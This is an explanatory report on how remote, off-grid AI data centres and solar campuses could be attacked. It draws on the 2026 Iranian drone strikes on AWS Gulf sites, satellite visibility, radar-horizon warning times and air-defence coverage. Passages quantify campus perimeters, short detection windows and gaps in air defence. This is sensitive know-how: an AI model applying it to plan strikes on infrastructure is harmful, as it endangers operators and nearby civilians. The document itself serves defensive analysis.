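# Physical vulnerability of remote, off-grid data centres and solar installations to attack

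## Why large computing sites are moving to remote land with their own power

A data centre is a building or campus of computers with the power, cooling and network equipment they need. The computers sit in racks, tall cabinets that hold stacks of servers and network switches. The site also has transformers that reduce the incoming electricity to a usable voltage, batteries that carry the load through short interruptions, generators for longer ones, and a cooling plant. AI data centres now usually cool their chips with liquid piped directly to them, which ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, calls the industry standard. The Lincoln Institute's *Data Drain* reports that a conventional data centre draws as much electricity as 10,000 to 25,000 households, and that a large AI data centre can draw as much as 100,000 households or more.

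The AI sites are distinctive for their compute clusters, in which many AI chips are linked to work on one task. Reinhardt (2025), in *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers to Deliver Scalable Power via Offgrid AI*, cites a reported 200,000 chips and 280 megawatts (MW) for Colossus, the cluster Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis. The top-ranked scientific supercomputer of the time had 44,000 chips.

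Clusters do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training produces an AI model by processing vast quantities of data, often for months, and adjusting the model weights, the numbers that make up the model. Inference runs the finished model for users. Inference sites tend to be near users because users notice delay, according to the University of Texas's Bureau of Economic Geology. During training, no users are waiting for a response. Training also tolerates interruption better, because operators regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model from which a stopped run can resume. Training therefore suits cheap, empty land, though an operator can also run inference there once the chips are in place.

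### Three ways of getting power

Most data centres are grid-supplied, meaning they draw power from the public network and start their own generators only when it fails. An off-grid site has no working connection to the public network. An islandable site has a connection but can open a breaker to disconnect and run on its own generation. Engineers call any site islanded while it runs only on local generation, whether temporarily or permanently.

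Developers prefer the term "behind-the-meter power", meaning generation on the customer's side of the grid meter, but the term doesn't specify whether the site also has a grid connection. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, complain that the industry uses the terms for these arrangements interchangeably. They also explain that a data centre whose private plant sells surplus power to the grid is not independent of it, even if the plant never buys power, because the site still shares the grid's frequency and disturbances through the plant. The law firm Troutman (2026) adds that some off-grid developers have considered a small grid link for emergencies, and that the generators may stand on a neighbouring plot and supply the data centre by private line.

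The term "off-grid" refers only to a data centre's power supply. An off-grid site still needs links to outside networks, usually optical fibre, to receive work and return results, whereas a grid-powered site may have no outside network link, as with some military systems. Disconnecting from the public grid protects a site from grid blackouts, but it does not stop a hacker from copying AI model weights stored there.

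### The queue for the grid and the queue for turbines

Developers generate their own power mainly because they can't get grid power soon enough. *Powering Data Centers* (2025), a guide by the law firm Orrick, reports transmission delays of around a decade in some jurisdictions. Fierce Network's *Data centers eye solar for energy independence* reports that a new US power source takes five years or more to connect to the grid, up from less than two a decade ago.

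Operators accept the higher cost of on-site power because waiting for a grid connection could lose them far more in revenue. *Beyond the Grid* (Curcio, 2026) compared nine on-site technologies with grid supply and found none cheaper. An efficient gas plant made electricity at $47 per megawatt-hour, but the cost for a complete site was about $114. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a plant for an islanded data centre of one gigawatt (GW, or 1,000 MW) costs about $5 billion, and that the same gigawatt can earn $100 billion a year from inference. On those numbers, the revenue lost in a year of waiting for the grid would pay for 20 such plants. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells data to this industry and its revenue figure is generous, but even a tenth of that revenue would cover the cost of the plant in six months.

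Developers who build their own gas plants to avoid waiting for a grid connection then face a wait for large turbines, which are scarce. *AI Data Centers Go Off the Grid* describes companies making do with atypical generators. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*, a June 2026 analysis based on permits and satellite images, found plans to use lorry-mounted turbines and converted airliner engines. Gas plants also need a pipeline, and New Mexico blocked the one meant for a 2.45 GW plant at an OpenAI campus. Much of solar's appeal is that it needs neither turbines nor a pipeline, and that mass-produced panels and batteries are plentiful.

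Sites with their own power are not always remote. One of the sites in Cleanview's analysis is in Virginia, where some residents live a few hundred feet from the turbines. Developers seek empty land because they need the acreage, most of all for solar.

### A desert solar campus, part by part

Solar panels cover nearly all the ground on a solar-powered campus. Cables carry their direct current to inverters, which convert it to alternating current. Transformers raise the voltage to carry power across the site and lower it again at the data halls. Rows of container-sized batteries charge by day and discharge by night, and many designs add gas or diesel engines for long spells of cloud. A control system keeps supply and demand in balance from moment to moment. The site also has the data halls with their cooling equipment, a fibre route, an access road and a fence. Not every design needs inverters.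 *Technoeconomic Analysis of Microgrids for AI Data Centers* compares layouts that use direct current throughout with conventional ones, and estimates an average saving of 17% from removing the inverters and their losses.

The panels take so much room because they must collect a whole day's energy in a few hours. Vernon (2024), in *How to Make Off Grid Data Centers Affordable*, modelled a 100 MW data centre in the sunniest parts of the American south-west and arrived at 526 to 606 MW of panels, even with generators supplying 1% of the energy. Casey Handmer and Weickert, who advocate running data centres on solar panels and batteries alone, allow about 15 acres of solar for each megawatt of load. For a 1 GW load:

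- area: 1,000 MW × 15 acres = 15,000 acres, or about 61 square kilometres
- side of a square with that area: √61 ≈ 7.8 km
- boundary: 4 × 7.8 ≈ 31 km

A site's area grows in proportion to its load, but its boundary grows only with the square root of the load. The boundary in kilometres happens to be close to the square root of the load in megawatts, so a 100 MW site has a boundary of about 10 km and a 1,000 MW site about 31 km. A large campus therefore has less fence to watch per megawatt than a small one, but far more in total.

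Fifteen acres per megawatt is a low figure. The best-known earlier design is in a December 2024 white paper, *Fast, Scalable, Clean, and Cheap Enough*, by five researchers from the payments company Stripe, the site-finding firm Paces and the developer Scale Microgrids. Reinhardt reproduces its layout for a steady 500 MW, enough for about 360,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The solar fields would need roughly five million panels and cover 19.7 square miles (51 square kilometres), nearly the area of Manhattan, or about 25 acres per megawatt. At the same ratio, a 1 GW site would cover 102 square kilometres and have a boundary of about 40 km. Panel spacing probably accounts for much of the difference between the two per-megawatt figures, since the white paper's design needs more land even though gas engines supply some of its power.

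In the same layout, the backup gas plant takes up 0.04 square miles and the batteries 0.12. Panels cover more than 99% of the power system's land, so guarding them is a very different job from guarding the gas plant and batteries, which together occupy less than half a square kilometre.

The systems proposed in the white paper still use some fuel. *Off-grid solar-plus-storage could power data centers used for training AI models*, in pv magazine, reports that power from a system getting 44% of its energy from the sun would cost about as much as power from an off-grid gas turbine. At 90% solar, it would cost more than that but well under what Microsoft had agreed to pay for power from the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The white paper identifies room for 1,200 GW of such sites in the south-west, all near gas pipelines. It also raises the possibility that designers could leave out the generators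 altogether at sites used for training, which can stop and restart.

Winter makes it difficult to run a large computing site on off-grid solar. According to *Powering Hyperscale AI Data Centers with Off-grid Solar, Battery, and Hydrogen*, batteries alone cannot economically close the seasonal gap at a 1 GW site, and the paper proposes storing hydrogen in salt caverns. Reinhardt says many places go about 18 hours without useful sun, so a 1 GW site would need about 18 gigawatt-hours of storage just to get through an ordinary night.

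### What exists at the end of 2026

Cleanview's June analysis counted four US data centres with their own primary power, totalling 2 GW, and projected 3 GW by the end of 2026. Holbrook and colleagues also forecast about 3 GW. Both forecasts may already be low. Cleanview's October update, *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*, reports that operating capacity had nearly doubled since June, which would put it close to 4 GW, and that capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled. Part of the gap may arise because Holbrook and colleagues count the computers' load, while Cleanview's tracker lists the generators' rated output, which is normally larger.

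By either figure, sites with their own power probably account for less than a tenth of the US data centre total today. *How Many Solar Panels Would It Take To Replace Grid Electricity* (Sharp, 2026) cites Goldman Sachs figures of 31 GW for all US data centres in 2025 and a forecast 66 GW for 2027.

Most of that capacity burns gas, as will most of what is planned. Cleanview tracks more than 100 gas plants for data centres, and Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of firm equipment orders. Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* puts permits in Texas alone at about 26 GW. However, announcements are a poor guide to what gets built. Fermi America described its giant Texas project as under construction while satellite images showed months without noticeable work. The project had stalled because it had no tenant and so could not raise the money. Cleanview's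 forecast for the end of 2027 ranges from 5 GW to 13 GW.

It is hard to tell how many of these sites are truly off-grid, and the status of individual sites keeps changing. Latitude Media reported in April 2026 that few, if any, off-grid projects of gigawatt size were complete, and that developers expected such sites to remain a small share of the market. One developer said customers still wanted a grid connection as a "safety net", even if it came five years later. Thomas (2026), in *Scoop*, describes Amazon's plan for GW Ranch in West Texas as 35 gas turbines with up to 7.65 GW of output, disconnected from the Texas grid at first and designed to join it later. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) reports that on 29 November Musk announced a grid connection of almost 1 GW for Colossus 2, which had started on its own turbines. The utility's last documented approval was for more than 100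 MW.

GW Ranch also shows that gas generation needs much less land than solar. pv magazine's *Inside the massive private power grids fueling the U.S. data center boom* (2026) gives the site's area as 8,000 acres, including the land for up to 750 MW of solar. That is about one acre per megawatt of gas generation, compared with 15 to 25 acres per megawatt of load for a solar campus.

Far less computing runs on off-grid solar. The best-known example is in Sparks, Nevada, where the data centre builder Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials started a site in June 2025 that runs on solar panels and used car batteries. Crusoe (2025) described the site as "off-grid" at launch. It began with 1 MW of computing, a 20-acre solar array and about 10 acres of batteries, according to Latitude Media. Over seven months, the power system was available 99.2% of the time, which means roughly 40 hours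 of outage. Crusoe's cloud service reached 99.9% because it uses the grid as backup, according to Crusoe (2026). The site can also run disconnected from the grid.

The site will also soon rely more on that backup unless the partners add generation. They are expanding from four computing modules to 24, and ESS News' *Second-life EV batteries get tick from US data center operator* puts the new demand at 20 MW. The batteries can deliver 12 MW and store 63 MWh, equivalent to about three hours of the new load. Redwood's chief executive speaks of expanding "on the same energy infrastructure".

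A purer case is a bitcoin-mining site at Tonopah, also in Nevada, where pv magazine reports that TeslaWatt has run computers on solar panels and batteries since February 2025 and expected to reach nearly 9 MW this year. Bitcoin miners tolerate power interruptions, and Reinhardt suggested using them as a trial before anyone connects AI chips. TechRadar's *Every solar plant is a latent data center* describes how a start-up called Rune has attached computing modules directly to a 200 MW solar farm in Texas, with no grid connection of their own. The 61-square-kilometre campus has not yet been built.

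### Who might attack, and what decides the harm

There is no public record of an attack on a remote, off-grid data centre. Estimates of the effects of such an attack have to draw on the 2026 strikes on Gulf data centres, attacks on other energy sites, strategic modelling, and engineering and industry figures, such as these areas and project counts, which no actual attack has tested.

The threat to a site depends largely on the attacker. A state can send missiles or one-way attack drones (uncrewed aircraft that carry a warhead and destroy themselves on the target), which fly over any fence. A sabotage team comes overland with training, equipment and a plan. A lone individual has much less of all three and may attack whatever is nearest the road.

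An attacker must first find the site, and a field of panels several kilometres across is difficult to hide. Distance deters casual intruders, but it also lengthens the response time, the interval between the first alarm and the arrival of guards or police able to stop someone. The damage depends on whether the attacker can reach only one of five million panels or something the whole site relies on. Recovery depends on spare parts, roads, crews, and whether a grid connection can carry the load during repairs. If a checkpoint survives elsewhere, a training run loses only the work done since its last save, but the operator may go without the chips for months. Having fewer neighbours should also reduce collateral damage, the incidental harm an attack does to civilians and their property.

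## What the 2026 strikes on Gulf data centres damaged

The closest evidence is Iran's repeated strikes in 2026 on Gulf data centres used by Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing and storage to other organisations. According to DefenseScoop's *Commercial data centers emerge as targets in modern warfare*, the first attack was probably the first publicly confirmed combat hit on a very large data centre run by a US company. The sites ran everyday software for banks and delivery firms. The strikes are good evidence of how damage spreads inside a computing building, but they reveal little about off-grid power because the sites drew mains power.

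### The attacks, from March to November

The war began on 28 February with US and Israeli strikes on Iran. AWS eventually confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its data centre sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and that a strike close to a third, in Bahrain, had damaged it too. The first UAE site was hit on the afternoon of 1 March. In public notices reproduced in IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026), AWS first reported a "localized power issue", then wrote about five hours after the impact that "objects" had struck the building and started a fire. The second UAE site lost power about 17 hours after the first. By then it was Monday morning in the Gulf but still Sunday evening at AWS's offices in Seattle, which may be why most accounts date both losses to 1 March.

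Iran's Fars News Agency claimed that the attack on the Bahrain data centre was deliberate and meant to identify the role of such centres in supporting enemy military and intelligence work (Fortune, 2026). Amazon declined to comment. The claim is odd because Bahrain's was the only one of the three sites that Iran did not hit directly. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes it as highly unlikely that Iran knew whether US or Israeli forces used these buildings. A military contractor quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* said that classified US work stays in US-only facilities, though contractors' data may have been affected.

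Amazon blamed "drone activity" for another disruption to AWS's operation in Bahrain in March, according to Republic World's *Amazon Bahrain Data Centres Damaged Following Recent Iranian Military Strikes*. On 1 April, Bahrain's interior ministry reported a fire at a company's premises after an Iranian attack, and the Financial Times reported damage to AWS.

A day earlier, Iran had named 18 technology companies as legitimate targets. Centrum.cz's *Cloud není připraven na válku* describes all 18 as American, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Google and Oracle, but EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that the list also included G42, the UAE's leading AI company.

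Reports of damage to an Oracle site in Dubai, about a month after the first strikes, rest on much weaker evidence. The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026) covered an Oracle executive's October comments on the company's Gulf data centres. It mentioned the attacks on Amazon but no damage to Oracle.

The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June to end the war, but were fighting again by July. On 21 July Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's central infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Altawell (2026), in *Iran's IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, noted that nobody could independently verify this claim. Bloomberg then compared Iran's photographs with European satellite images and found damage at two sites, one of them a telephone company's data centre that houses Amazon Web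 Services equipment. The conflict monitor ACLED recorded four strikes on the two sites in the week of 18 to 24 July.

Clubic's *D'après les images satellite, l'Iran a bien détruit les data centers d'Amazon* reports these findings, but its headline overstates them by saying that Iran destroyed the data centres. The analyst who examined the images confirmed damage but could not tell how much. The images are coarse, and sharper ones are scarce because two US satellite companies restricted their coverage of the war zone at Washington's request.

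The war had not ended by mid-November, when US Central Command said it had shot down two Iranian drones heading for Bahrain. President Trump said the Gulf allies had asked him to hold off on further strikes on Iran, according to The New Arab's *US says thwarted Iranian drone attack on Bahrain*.

### From impact to outage

According to AWS, the impact at the first UAE site threw sparks and started a fire, and the fire service shut off both the mains and the generators while fighting it. Hours later, AWS was still waiting for permission to restore power. Backup generators protect a data centre against the loss of its grid connection, but they can't keep it running if the fire service requires them to be off.

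Water did further damage. *Amazon says 3 data centers were damaged by drone strikes*, a Business Insider article republished by JBizNews, draws on an internal Amazon document. It reports that one UAE site had "major structural damage" and 3 to 4 centimetres of water on the floor, which later fell to less than one centimetre. The damage put 19 racks out of action, 14 of them belonging to EC2, the AWS service that rents out computers.

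The building also lost its cooling because the air-handling units stopped when the power failed. Some units had mechanical faults too, so restoring power alone would not have restarted them all. Amazon evacuated the staff and monitored conditions through 30 cameras. A small fire at a second site was put out, but nobody could enter without government approval. The document attributes the damage there to an "indirect impact", whereas AWS said publicly that drones had struck two UAE sites directly.

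Nineteen racks are a small part of a large data centre. Most of the computing went down because the building had no power or cooling and engineers could not get in, not because a drone had hit the machines. The early count can't include all the damage, because AWS later gave up on recovering some of the data in the UAE. Either the document missed a lot of damaged equipment or more equipment failed in the following months.

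### Why the spare sites did not save the service

AWS groups its data centres into regions and, to prepare for the loss of a building, divides each region into at least three availability zones. Each zone has one or more data centres with their own power, cooling and network connections, and is far enough from the others that one fire or flood should not reach two zones. Chan (2026) reports in *Iran's revenge* that all the zones in a region are still within 100 kilometres of each other. They have to be fairly close because they exchange data constantly, and distance adds delay that users notice. Light takes about half a millisecond to travel 100 kilometres through optical fibre.

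The design largely withstood the loss of one zone. In the 17 hours between the two UAE failures, AWS's main storage service, S3, worked normally. Software that customers had spread across several zones kept running, though customers trying to set up replacement machines ran into errors and delays.

When a second zone failed, S3 and DynamoDB, a widely used database service, began rejecting large numbers of attempts to store or retrieve data. Other AWS services that depend on those two also failed. Machines already running in the third zone mostly continued, but for a time customers could not start new ones anywhere in the region. The website customers use to manage their systems also stopped working properly, just as many of them needed it to move elsewhere. AWS had advised customers on the first day to move to another zone or region, and anyone who moved to the zone that failed next would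 have lost service twice.

The two zones were lost 17 hours apart, but the first could not be repaired before the second was lost, so both were out at the same time. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* describes the losses as simultaneous.

Availability zones work well when failures are independent, and an attacker makes them dependent. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of three zones has a 1% chance of failing in a given period:

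- independent failures: the chance of losing at least two zones is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or about 1 in 3,400
- a 1% chance of war, in which each zone has an even chance of being hit: 0.01 × (3 × 0.5² × 0.5 + 0.5³) = 0.005, or 1 in 200

In the war case, each zone has a 0.5% chance of loss instead of 1%, but the region is about 17 times as likely to lose two zones because the same war threatens all of them.

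The outage quickly affected the public. Tom's Hardware lists disruption at the delivery and ride-hailing company Careem, two payment firms and three large UAE banks. The disruption was mostly limited to the Gulf. Chan contrasts it with earlier AWS outages caused by software, which disrupted services worldwide.

### Recovery

AWS's forecasts grew longer as its engineers learned more:

- 1 March: recovery was "multiple hours away"
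- 2 March: it would take "at least a day"
- 3 March, Gulf time: it would be "prolonged"
- 15 September: AWS gave no date for restoring service in either country

By 3 March AWS had changed S3's software so that customers could store new data and read it back. Data stored before the attack was harder to recover, because AWS had to restore the damaged equipment first. In a September statement, reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in the first UAE zone it had lost. It was still working on the other two zones. In March AWS had described one of these as operating normally, and it did not explain in the statement what happened there.

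The outcome was worse in Bahrain. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that data held only in that region is gone. One zone failed in March, and the loss of a second in April took the whole region offline. AWS admitted that the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand" (Tangermann, 2026, *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*). AWS has promised its next report on Bahrain for early 2027, nearly a year after the first strike.

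A Wall Street Journal article from the same week, republished by the Hindustan Times as *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026), described the sites as still mostly offline. Most customers had long since recovered. AWS said they had restarted in other regions from backups or from data they could still copy out. Amazon stopped billing in the affected regions and had issued $150 million in credits by the end of April, according to Centrum.cz.

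These months probably overstate how long it would take to repair a data centre after one drone strike in a country at peace, but nobody has published a figure for by how much. AWS was working in a war zone, and Iran attacked its Bahrain operation again in April and July. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz also delayed some data-centre construction in the Gulf and may have held up replacement equipment.

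### Investment in the Gulf since the strikes

The attacks have made building in the Gulf more expensive but have not stopped it. In late October, EnterpriseAM reported that work on more than $100 billion of large AI projects had generally continued, despite a sharp rise in insurance costs. Some projects were late, partly because of worldwide shortages. Tahir Gok, a consultant on the region's data centres, rated the Middle East a couple of steps ahead of Europe for growth at the start of the year, but by October he was advising people to "wait and see".

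Oracle is still expanding. An executive told The National that the company had added a couple of data centres in the UAE and Saudi Arabia in six months and would add more in the next six. Oracle is reluctant to disclose all their locations in case "bad actors" find out. Customers have also begun asking about "digital embassies", which would let them move a national cloud service to another country while their own government keeps control of it.

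The largest project at stake is a 5 GW AI campus that G42 is leading in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI was expected to take 1 GW of it but had not signed a lease by September. The strikes can't fully explain this, since OpenAI had announced its part in the campus in May 2025, nine months before the war. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) described Stargate UAE, the part of the project linked to OpenAI, as still under construction in late October.

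The UAE is considering spreading the planned computing across the country, and officials have hinted at underground data centres. Neither plan is final. Replacing chips destroyed in an attack could also become harder, because US export rules let G42 and its subsidiary Core42 buy advanced American chips without a licence only until 6 April 2027. After that, they might need US government approval.

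Iran has repeated its threats. In October the speaker of its parliament warned governments and investors in the region not to give land, energy or money to AI companies that aid attacks on Iran.

### What carries over to a remote training campus

A remote training campus would differ from the struck AWS sites in location, power supply and customers. The internal document's site codes suggest Dubai, whereas Tom's Hardware's September article places the UAE sites in Abu Dhabi. In either case, the sites had to be near the other zones in their region. They had mains power and backup generators, and their customers were businesses whose own users expected an immediate response.

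Damage should spread in the same way inside remote, off-grid data centres, because the way it spread in the Gulf had little to do with the buildings' location. A fire crew will want to isolate burning equipment from every source of electricity, including utility lines, gas turbines and batteries, so owning a power plant would not have kept the first UAE site running. Water on the floor and broken cooling equipment would also stop an AI cluster, and each lost rack would probably cost more because AI hardware is so expensive. The Wall Street Journal described AI campuses as larger and costlier targets than the sites Iran hit.

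AWS customers with copies in another region restarted there, while those who had kept everything in Bahrain lost it. To restart after an attack, a training run would similarly need a recent checkpoint stored well away from the campus. A second copy in another building on the same site would protect against a fire in one building but might not survive an attack on both.

Distance between buildings also gives limited protection. AWS's zones can be tens of kilometres apart, yet Iran disabled two in less than a day. A 1 GW solar campus would be only about 8 kilometres across. Spacing out its buildings would stop a fire or a single warhead from destroying several at once, but an attacker with enough drones could send one to each building.

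An operator also cannot count on civilian work to keep its site safe. If RUSI is right, Iran struck these sites without knowing whether they did any military computing. Whether such a strike is lawful depends partly on what the building is used for, but an attacker may be guessing at that use.

The failure of availability zones has no close parallel at a training campus. A large cluster works on one task at one site, so there is usually no second zone to lose or to take over. But halting a training run does not interrupt services such as bank payments. If the operator also runs inference on the campus, its inference users are in much the same position as AWS's customers were, unless the operator has spare capacity elsewhere.

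The Gulf repair times are harder to apply to a remote, off-grid campus. A lone saboteur in Nevada would not bring the repeated attacks and shipping problems that AWS faced, which should make repairs quicker. But a remote campus might have to wait for scarce AI chips, and if the attack had damaged its power plant, it would have to get that working before it could restart. AWS's notices describe damage to buildings, cooling and power delivery, but not to any large plant supplying a site, and the UAE buildings could draw on a public grid once they were safe to switch on.

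## How a remote site is found and reached from the air

The drones that struck AWS's buildings in the UAE got past some of the densest air defences in the world. A remote campus would probably have fewer defences and would be much easier to spot from above. Nobody is known to have attacked one from the air, so the evidence comes from analysts' satellite tracking of data centres, radar geometry, interception counts in the 2026 war, and attacks on a Saudi oil plant and Russian airbases.

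### What satellites show

A solar campus of 61 square kilometres is too large to hide. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph most of the world's land every few days, and anyone can download the pictures for free. Each pixel covers a square 10 metres across, so the campus would fill about 610,000 pixels, and a building the size of a football pitch about 70.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the research organisation uses such pictures. It learns of data centres from news, company announcements and its own earlier searches. It checks free images for cleared land and new buildings, then buys sharper ones to measure the cooling equipment, from which it estimates how much power the computers draw. Much of its other information comes from permits for generators and turbines, which often give the address and the number of buildings planned. For OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas,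 six separate sources put the power of each building between 139 and 190 MW. On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, though the true share could be between 30% and 79%.

Power plants are just as visible. Cleanview commissioned satellite images of xAI's two sites around Memphis and counted nearly 60 turbines. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that photographs taken from an aircraft in 2025 had shown 35 turbines at Colossus when xAI's permits covered only 15. The size of an off-grid solar campus is even easier to estimate, because the panels have to match the load. At 15 to 25 acres per megawatt, an analyst who measured 15,000 acres of panels could put the load at between 600 MW and 1 GW from the panels alone.

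Aerial and satellite images reveal much less about the work inside. The Federation of American Scientists notes that optical satellites cannot photograph chips or racks through a roof, and that parked vehicles may be the only sign of activity once a site is running. Images taken during construction sometimes show how many rows of racks the builder planned. Epoch AI often can't tell which company uses a data centre, or how much of it, because AI developers rent computing under secret agreements. Images also don't show whether a hall is training a model or answering users' questions. An attacker would therefore need inside information to stop a particular training run, though not to destroy an expensive American site.

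A small data centre in a city can go unnoticed inside an ordinary commercial or industrial building. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could reliably find even very large data centres from imagery alone without a rough location, because the buildings can look so generic. Once analysts have that location, a large site is hard to hide in a city because it needs permits, a substation and usually rows of outdoor cooling equipment. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that data centres are easy to find because they must be near good supplies of electricity and water. That reasoning applies poorly to an off-grid solar site, but the site's several million panels make it conspicuous.

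Keeping its location secret therefore does very little to protect a remote campus, as Iran demonstrated during the war. On 3 April an officer of Iran's Revolutionary Guards released a video threatening Stargate UAE, which G42 is building on about 19 square kilometres of desert south of Abu Dhabi. The video opened with a blurred satellite view, then cut to sharp night-vision footage of the campus under the words "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google", according to The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026). The officer threatened to attack only if the United States bombed Iranian power and desalination plants, according to Small Wars Journal's *Iran’s Stargate Threat* (2026). Iran had not carried out the threat by 6 April.

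Restrictions on American satellite pictures did not stop Iran from getting pictures elsewhere. Planet Labs, which can photograph most of the world's land daily, was one of several American companies that restricted their coverage of the war. It began delaying its images of the Gulf on 6 March and withheld them indefinitely from early April. Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026) found no evidence that Iran had ever used American images, and reported that it had its own satellite data and pictures from China. Sam Lair, a researcher quoted in the article, thought a two-week delay was enough to stop an enemy from using images for targeting. That is reasonable for ships and troops, which move, but a data centre stays in place, so an old picture of it is as useful as a new one.

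### Minutes of warning

A ground radar cannot detect an aircraft below its horizon. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines while the Earth's surface curves away beneath them, so a low-flying drone or missile stays hidden until it is fairly close. RF Cafe's *Radar Horizon / Line of Sight*, which reproduces a chapter from an electronic warfare handbook, explains that the atmosphere bends the beam slightly downwards. Engineers allow for this by using four-thirds of the Earth's actual radius in their calculations.

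From a height *h* above a sphere of radius *R*, the distance to the horizon is roughly √(2*Rh*). Four-thirds of the Earth's 6,371 km radius is about 8,495 km. With *h* in metres and the answer in kilometres, the formula becomes 4.12√*h*. The radar and the aircraft each have a horizon, and the radar can first detect the aircraft when the distance between them equals the sum of the two:

*d* ≈ 4.12(√*h*₁ + √*h*₂)

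Here *d* is the distance in kilometres, and *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the heights of the radar and the aircraft in metres. RF Essentials calculates a distance of 63.8 km for a radar at 30 metres and an aircraft at 100 metres.

A radar on a 10-metre mast has a range of 4.12 × (3.16 + 7.07), or about 42 km, against an aircraft flying at 50 metres. A drone flying at 185 km/h, about the speed of Iran's Shahed-136, would cover that distance in about 14 minutes. A cruise missile flying at 250 metres per second would cover it in under three minutes. The table gives the warning time for the same aircraft with the radar at three heights.

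| Height of radar | Detection range | Warning of drone | Warning of cruise missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m (mast) | 42 km | 14 min | 2.8 min |
| 30 m (tower) | 52 km | 17 min | 3.4 min |
| 3,000 m (aircraft) | 255 km | 83 min | 17 min |

A taller mast helps only a little because radar range grows with the square root of height. For a large improvement, a defender has to put the radar in an aircraft or under a tethered balloon, or place extra sensors well outside the site. A radar 30 km out in the direction of the threat would add about ten minutes of warning against the drone and two against the missile. Outlying sensors are easier to place on empty land than in a city, if the operator or the armed forces can get permission to use the land.

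These times are upper limits. A small drone reflects little energy, so a radar may miss it well inside the horizon, and hills or buildings can hide it for longer. Flat desert has few of either. It usually has less air traffic too, which could matter as much as the clear view because targets must be identified. *National Cruise Missile Defense*, a US Congressional Budget Office study of how to protect the whole country, warns that defenders would have to identify a target positively before firing because so many civilian aircraft share the sky. With only minutes of warning, any hesitation could leave no time to fire. Errors can also destroy friendly aircraft, as in the first week of the 2026 war, when Kuwait's air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters by mistake.

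Open desert helps defenders see an air attack coming only if they are watching the direction it comes from. On 14 September 2019, drones and cruise missiles hit the Abqaiq oil-processing plant and the Khurais oilfield in Saudi Arabia. The Saudi defence ministry counted 18 drones and seven cruise missiles, according to Middle East Forum's *Are Air Defense Systems Ready to Confront Drone Swarms?* The attack temporarily cut the country's crude output by more than half, as *Saudi attack will prompt a rethink of air defences* (2019) reports. The American and Saudi governments blamed Iran, which denied involvement.

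Abqaiq was defended, reportedly by American Patriot missiles, radar-directed guns and short-range missiles, but none of them stopped the attack. A Patriot radar of that time covered an arc of only 120 degrees, and two accounts suggest that the defences were facing the wrong way. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, judged from overhead images that the Patriots were pointing south, towards Yemen. The Washington Institute's *Plugging the Gaps in Saudi Arabia’s Air Defenses* describes most of the area's defences as facing east and the attack as coming from the north.

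CSIS estimated that the defenders would have had no more than two minutes to react even if they had detected the attack, and the Washington Institute estimated two to three. Both figures are close to the warning time calculated for a radar on a low mast facing a cruise missile. The Washington Institute adds that there had been hints of an attack on social media and in local reports, but the air defence network did not act on them. Neither organisation blamed the interceptor missiles. CSIS wanted elevated sensors that cover every direction, while the Washington Institute put more weight on training, better use of existing warnings and shared radar data between Gulf states.

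A desert campus would need the same all-round watch, since an aircraft can approach across open ground from any side. It would also need a link to the national warning network, which an enemy can attack separately. *The Eroding Shield* (2026), an assessment by JINSA, another Washington think tank, reports that Iranian strikes on major radars and their communications weakened detection across the Gulf in 2026. A site that relied entirely on distant radars would have lost some of its warning even if it was not attacked itself.

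### Who gets air defence

Area defence protects a region from air attack, and point defence protects one site. The best-known area system is Patriot, a lorry-mounted battery that can shoot down aircraft and missiles. Governments own few such batteries and put them where each can protect the most people, military equipment or industry, usually around cities and bases. The Washington Institute describes this pattern in Saudi Arabia, where radars and interceptors cover only "strategic segments" of a country with vast stretches of empty land.

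A ground-based radar with a range of 42 km covers a circle of about 5,500 square kilometres. The 48 adjoining US states have about 7.7 million square kilometres of land, so covering them would take about 1,400 such radars even if the circles fitted together without overlapping. The Congressional Budget Office found that radar range affected the effectiveness of cruise missile defence more than anything else, Breaking Defense (2021) reported. The cheapest nationwide systems the office examined used airborne or space-based radars, along with missiles and fighters, and would have cost about $75 billion to $180 billion over 20 years.

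A data centre in a capital city gets some protection because the army is defending the capital. A remote campus gets area defence only if a government decides that the campus warrants its own air-defence battery. Dennis Murphy, a researcher quoted in Small Wars Journal, says that commercial data centres "lack dedicated air defenses". The largest campuses might eventually get them. In a commentary for the Modern War Institute at West Point, two Naval War College professors predict that sites with their own power and transmission lines will become national strategic assets in need of defence.

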